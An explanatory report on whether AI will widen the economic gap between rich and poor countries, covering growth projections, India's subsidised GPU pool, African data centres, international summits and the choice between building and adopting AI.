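It is unclear whether data workers are losing income. In South Asia, generative AI has reduced monthly job listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most readily replace, according to the Bank. That figure does not measure routine labelling separately, though such work also seems easy to replace. If these jobs disappear, the harm they cause will end, but countries will also lose the wages, and workers who spent years labelling images will not necessarily have learned to design models.

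### Will poorer countries fall behind or catch up?

The United Nations Development Programme warns in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse a long decline in inequality between countries. Cerutti and colleagues (2025) simulate the world economy in the International Monetary Fund paper *The Global Impact of AI* and find that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Their result depends on how many jobs AI can affect, how well prepared a country is to use AI, and whether the country can get the data and technology it needs. Better preparation and access narrow the difference but probably do not remove it.

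The World Bank is more hopeful, arguing that poorer countries have more to gain and less to fear from AI than rich ones. In its press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation and could make another 16.2% substantially more productive, compared with 14.2% and 18.7% in high-income countries. Poorer countries thus have 3.6 jobs that could become more productive for each one at risk, while rich countries have 1.3.

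The Bank's growth projections nevertheless look much like the IMF's. The Bank starts by estimating a country's productivity gain as roughly the cost saving on each affected task multiplied by those tasks' share of the economy. If AI cuts costs by 15% in tasks that make up 4% of output, productivity rises by 0.6%, or by 0.3% if those tasks make up only 2%. Applied to 52 countries, this method gives advanced economies more than double the gain of emerging and developing ones, because they have more office work and already use more AI.

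In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises annual potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing ones. Both groups would grow faster, but emerging and developing economies would catch up more slowly. Over ten years, their output would grow by about 13% relative to that of advanced economies, compared with about 33% without AI. Incomes per person would converge more slowly still, because populations are generally growing faster in poorer countries. These averages also include China and India, so they may not be a good guide to growth in countries such as Malawi.

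The press release claims that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The report's foreword uses this claim to refer to extending medical, legal, educational and agricultural services, and there is some evidence for it. Rori, a tutoring system in Ghana, produced nearly a year's worth of mathematics learning for as little as $5 per student. No growth scenario in the report comes close to a century of economic development in ten years.

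The World Bank's optimism is easier to defend as a claim about what poorer countries could achieve if they used AI more. Its projections assume current rates of adoption, which could change. About 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, according to the Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. Adoption does not guarantee a gain, though. In Kenya, an AI adviser for small businesses helped those that were already doing well and hurt the weaker ones, whose owners more often followed generic advice that did not suit their businesses.

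AI could also close off a route to higher incomes that other countries have used. Services such as finance and information technology accounted for 2% of Kenya's jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of its growth. Automating such services could therefore remove a good part of a country's future growth even if few jobs were lost.

### Not building and not using

Most of the predicted divergence in income comes from differences in the use of AI. The World Bank's calculation depends on what work people do and how much AI they use, so the result for a country would be the same whether its models were built in California or at home. A country that trained a leading model but had unreliable electricity and few office jobs would still gain little. The evidence does not support the International AI Safety Report 2025's claim that the divide in research and development is the source of the inequality.

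When a country does not build leading models, the profits go abroad, along with most of the best-paid jobs and much of the tax. Irwin and colleagues argue that AI companies can shift profits to low-tax countries while the governments of their customers collect little. They propose a tax on tokens, paid where people use the model. At a 10% rate, Ghana's government would collect $100,000 for every $1 million that consumers there spend on AI. They acknowledge that the countries that host the companies could try to block such a tax.

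A country can also earn money from the AI boom without building models. Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of world exports of the goods AI depends on, such as chips, electronics and data-centre equipment. The leading exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. All five already had large manufacturing industries, and a country without one would find exporting these goods almost as hard as building a model.

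## Attempts to narrow the divide since the Paris and New Delhi summits

The International AI Safety Report 2025 judged that earlier attempts to close the divide had failed, and within weeks governments were promising new ones. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed a joint statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories wanted to avoid market concentration and help developing countries "build AI capacities", but they specified no funding or deadline. The United States and Britain refused to sign (Business Standard, 2025).

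Both countries endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers, including China and Russia. Nigeria and South Africa signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list. They may just be late, since others joined after Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers.

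The New Delhi declaration probably attracted more support because it requires so little. Its endorsers recognise the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy" AI. They only "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is voluntary and non-binding. In the passage on science, which is the most relevant to the divide, they mention a voluntary network through which institutions could pool their research capabilities. A government could endorse all of this without doing anything. Fortune called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", which is a fair description of the text.

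### India's pool of subsidised chips

In March 2024, before either summit, India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a publicly funded five-year programme with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore, or a little over $1 billion. More than 40% of this is for compute, according to an analysis cited in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026).

Under the scheme, companies such as Jio Platforms and Tata Communications buy GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and bid to supply time on them. The government pays part of the hourly price for users it approves. After three rounds of bidding, the average lowest bid was nearly Rs 115 per GPU-hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Start-ups and universities pay about Rs 65, or roughly 70 US cents, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards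 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

India's common compute pool grew quickly at first. The opening round brought in 18,693 GPUs, and the total passed 34,000 in May 2025 (Ministry of Electronics and IT, *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*, 2025). By March 2026 it had reached 38,231. If the chips average the computing power of one H100, the pool equals about 0.2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

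Much of the pool may be idle. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 chips running nonstop would supply that many hours in about ten days. The GPU-hours figure may leave out the companies building large models, in which case actual use is much higher. But in October a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government has agreed to let suppliers sell time to customers anywhere in the world until Indian demand picks up.

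Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI builders were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both reports could be right if companies want newer chips than the pool offers or can't wait for approval. In either case, the pool would poorly serve the people who need compute most.

For the next 10,000 GPUs, the government will buy five years of computing time from the suppliers in advance and allocate it as people apply. At Rs 115 an hour per chip, continuous use of all 10,000 would cost about Rs 5,000 crore over the five years, almost half the mission's budget. Users would pay some of that back, and weaker chips would cost less. But the chips will be old by the fifth year, and if demand stays low, taxpayers will bear the loss instead of the suppliers.

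The government selected 20 proposals for support under the programme, 12 for large multimodal models and eight for small language models. The programme's models so far include ones with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from the start-up Sarvam AI, multilingual models from BharatGen and a speech model from Gnani.AI. The International AI Safety Report 2025 found no evidence that companies' training schemes had produced such results.

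It is hard to say how many of these models would exist without the subsidy. Sarvam attracted private money in a $300 million funding round that valued it at $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* (2026), though the cheap compute may be one reason investors were interested. The government expects a stake of 1% to 2% in return for its support. University researchers have had a smaller part in the programme. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 were for government bodies and 27 for researchers or academia, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission*.

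India still depends on foreign suppliers. At least 77% of the GPUs in the first round came from Nvidia. Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) describes how the country's main private projects also rely on Nvidia chips. In November 2026 Sarvam announced a service for running open-weight models, including several Chinese ones. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* blames government policy more than Sarvam, arguing that India has picked a few firms to support without building the wider industry they need.

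### Compute in Africa

Cassava Technologies, Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa's company, is trying to build AI data centres across Africa with private money. It plans to install 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in five countries at a cost of $720 million, according to *Masiyiwa’s Cassava taps Silicon Valley’s Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026). *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (Bannier, 2026) reports that the Cape Town site had just over 2,000 by November 2026, about a sixth of the planned total. In September, Cassava and Vodafone Egypt launched another site, which offers computing time to government bodies and businesses (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*).

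Cassava seems to have enough demand for its chips, whereas India has had trouble finding users for its subsidised ones. *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Cape Town site is already full and that Cassava is seeking up to $1 billion from American and Middle Eastern investors, mostly to buy more chips. However, a company raising money has good reason to stress how busy it is, and it is much easier to find users for Cassava's 2,000 chips than for India's 38,000.

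Cassava aspires to have 40,000 GPUs by 2030, according to Ziaad Suleman, who runs its business in South Africa and Botswana. They would cost $2.4 billion at $60,000 per GPU, the average cost implied by the current plan. Boyd Chislett, chief executive of Africa Data Centres, said even that deployment would be small compared with major American sites.

It is unclear how much of this capacity will go to research. In October 2026 Cassava Technologies announced that it would host Nvidia's open models for African customers (*Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*). Local hosting can keep sensitive data in the region, but a bank that runs Nvidia's model in Cape Town is using AI rather than developing it.

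### Shared funds, data and skills

The Paris statement did launch one new source of money, a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", now called Current AI. It began with $400 million in pledges from governments, foundations and companies, and aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its remit covers data, model development, audits, compute and talent. At Cassava's average cost, the first $400 million would buy fewer than 7,000 chips. The money will probably achieve more if it is spent on things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as recordings of languages with few paying customers.

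Sahdev makes a similar argument about India's budget. The same computing power gets cheaper every year without government help, but nobody will collect data in India's many languages unless somebody pays for it. This is a strong argument for subsidising data, but a team with excellent data in a minor language still needs chips to train its model now, at current prices.

Countries with a common language can split the cost of building a language model. In Latin America, Chile's national AI centre coordinates Latam-GPT, a model that draws on texts from across the region. Leading models already handle Spanish well, so the most likely gain is in knowledge of local law, history and institutions. The project also gives local researchers practice in building a model.

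The United Nations mainly offers governments advice and a place to negotiate. At the Paris summit, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" and offered the UN as a platform for AI solidarity. The Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, provides for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. These could help a government with few experts decide what AI to buy or how to regulate it. They do not supply universities with chips or pay researchers' salaries, so any effect on the divide will be indirect.

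### Offers from the United States, China, India and the Gulf

In July 2025 President Trump created the American AI Exports Program, which helps companies sell packages of American AI, including chips, models and applications, abroad. The same month, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that, at a conference in Shanghai a year later, Beijing was offering the Global South training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over how the world governs AI. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said there that his country was ready to develop AI with China and other partners, and that regulation should not come first.

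The American programme offers better chips, but a country has to be able to pay for them and, in some cases, get an export licence. China's proposal appeals more to governments that want a say in the rules. China is less able to supply hardware, so its open-weight models and training may matter more to poorer countries than its chips.

India and the Gulf states offer alternatives. Indian suppliers can now sell computing time to foreigners, though not at the subsidised price. The Gulf's main contribution in Africa is capital. Besides the investors talking to Cassava, a UAE-based firm has set up a data-centre venture with MTN, Africa's largest mobile operator, with sites planned in South Africa and Nigeria. Gulf investors may also want to spread their risk after data centres at home became targets in the conflict involving the United States, Israel and Iran, as Popa notes.

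*Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) argues that these offers give countries in the Global South new choices and challenge American leadership. More choice should help buyers negotiate a better price, but it does less to reduce their dependence when the competing offers contain the same chips. For example, a data centre in Lagos with Emirati owners and Nvidia hardware would still be subject to American export rules.

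### Why cheap electricity is not enough

Some countries with plentiful energy hope to sell computing time abroad. In Armenia, the company Firebird plans to install 50,000 GPUs at a cost of up to $4 billion, about 16% of the country's annual GDP, according to Regional Post's *Armenia's “Stargate”*. It is not clear who the customers will be.

*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026), examines this strategy with a trade model of 85 countries. The model estimates what an hour of computing costs to produce in each country from the prices of hardware, electricity and buildings, correcting for subsidies that make energy look cheaper than it is. It then adds two costs of selling abroad: one for network delay, which rises with distance, and one for distrust between countries, which Lokshin calls a sovereignty premium. In the model, buyers choose the supplier with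 the lowest total cost, subject to limits on how much each country can supply.

Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of producing GPU time, and chips sell at a world price, so costs differ between countries by only 12% to 20%. Suppose an hour of GPU time costs $2.00 to produce in Germany, including $1.80 for hardware. A Kyrgyz company pays the same $1.80 for hardware. If its other costs are half those in Germany, its total is $1.90, or 5% less. A German customer willing to pay 6% more to keep data under German law will buy at home.

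Borrowing costs can matter more than power costs. If a local company's cost of capital is ten percentage points higher than that of a large cloud company from a rich country, each GPU-hour costs about $0.29 more. That is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers, and between a fifth and a quarter of the average bid in India's programme. A loan guarantee from a development bank might therefore help a local company more than a cheap power contract.

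Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most foreign investment in data centres among developing economies, though they are in the middle of the model's cost ranking. Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest potential producer, has 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in the industry. When Lokshin adds distrust by buyers in OECD countries to the model, developing countries lose nearly all their export potential. The size of that loss depends on the premium assumed for distrust, and distrust is much harder to measure than the price of electricity.

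Lokshin's model is about exports, so it is less discouraging for a government that wants compute for its own universities. Such a government does not have to win the trust of German customers, and its production costs need not be much higher than anyone else's, but it does have to find the money for the chips.

Governments also compete for data centres by cutting taxes. The World Bank mentions a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators, and warns that such deals can leave the public with the risk while companies take much of the profit. Lokshin's results are another reason for caution, because a tax break does not make foreign buyers trust a country's courts.

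### Does more compute lead to more research?

Counts of chips, hours and projects do not show whether GPU time leads to more research. Researchers who win GPU time are probably stronger than those who do not, and some would have published just as much without it. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won time with those who narrowly missed out, and follow their papers and models for several years. India could run such a test fairly cheaply, since researchers already have to apply to the government for subsidised time.

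Until someone does this, the evidence is indirect. Sarvam and BharatGen have built models, which suggests that cheap compute can help teams that already know how to use it. The low uptake of this compute in India suggests that many other researchers lack something else, perhaps data, experience or colleagues, and if so, they would gain little from another 10,000 GPUs.

### Building or adopting

The main objection to trying to build advanced AI in poorer countries is cost. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, an article for the Center for Global Development, Grigorian (2026) points out that many of these governments already have high debts and that the full cost of AI industrial policy is often poorly measured. They could instead improve governance and help businesses use existing AI. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, likewise says developing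 countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further and calls the race to build the biggest model a fool's errand for them, according to Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority*.

This argument is strong when the goal is to raise income, because most of the predicted gains come from using AI. A health ministry that spends $10 million on a tested screening tool will probably help more patients than one that spends it on chips.

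Advocates of national capacity are more worried about who controls the technology and who profits from it. *The Janus-Face of Innovation (2025)* argues that unequal access to AI innovation already exposes developing countries to digital dependency. United Nations University's *Algorithm divide* warns that AI is moving comparative advantage towards already dominant economies. One World Bank publication partly agrees, arguing that the more digitally advanced developing countries "cannot afford to be only passive consumers" because whoever owns the technology captures most of the gains. Adoption also relies on good foreign models, and other countries can restrict their supply.

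The disagreement is partly about timing. The World Bank accepts that importing tools is not enough and recommends that countries adopt AI, then adapt it to local needs, and eventually advance towards building their own. *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as examples of countries that moved from adopting AI to advancing it. The Emirates produced the Falcon models. But both countries are rich, so their experience is little guide to whether Kenya could follow the same path.

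A country that waits will be able to buy today's level of computing power for much less, but by then its best researchers may have left and foreign companies may have taken its customers. Waiting therefore makes most sense for a country with few AI researchers to lose. India has many, so its spending is easier to defend even if the chip pool is badly designed.

Countries could also build AI infrastructure together. DT Next's *Two speed AI* argues that no single developing country can afford the investment AI requires, and proposes shared platforms modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Twenty governments could match Cassava's planned 12,000 GPUs if each paid $36 million. This would be far too few GPUs to compete with OpenAI, but probably enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, given time. The governments would first have to agree on where to put the machines and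 who gets to use them.
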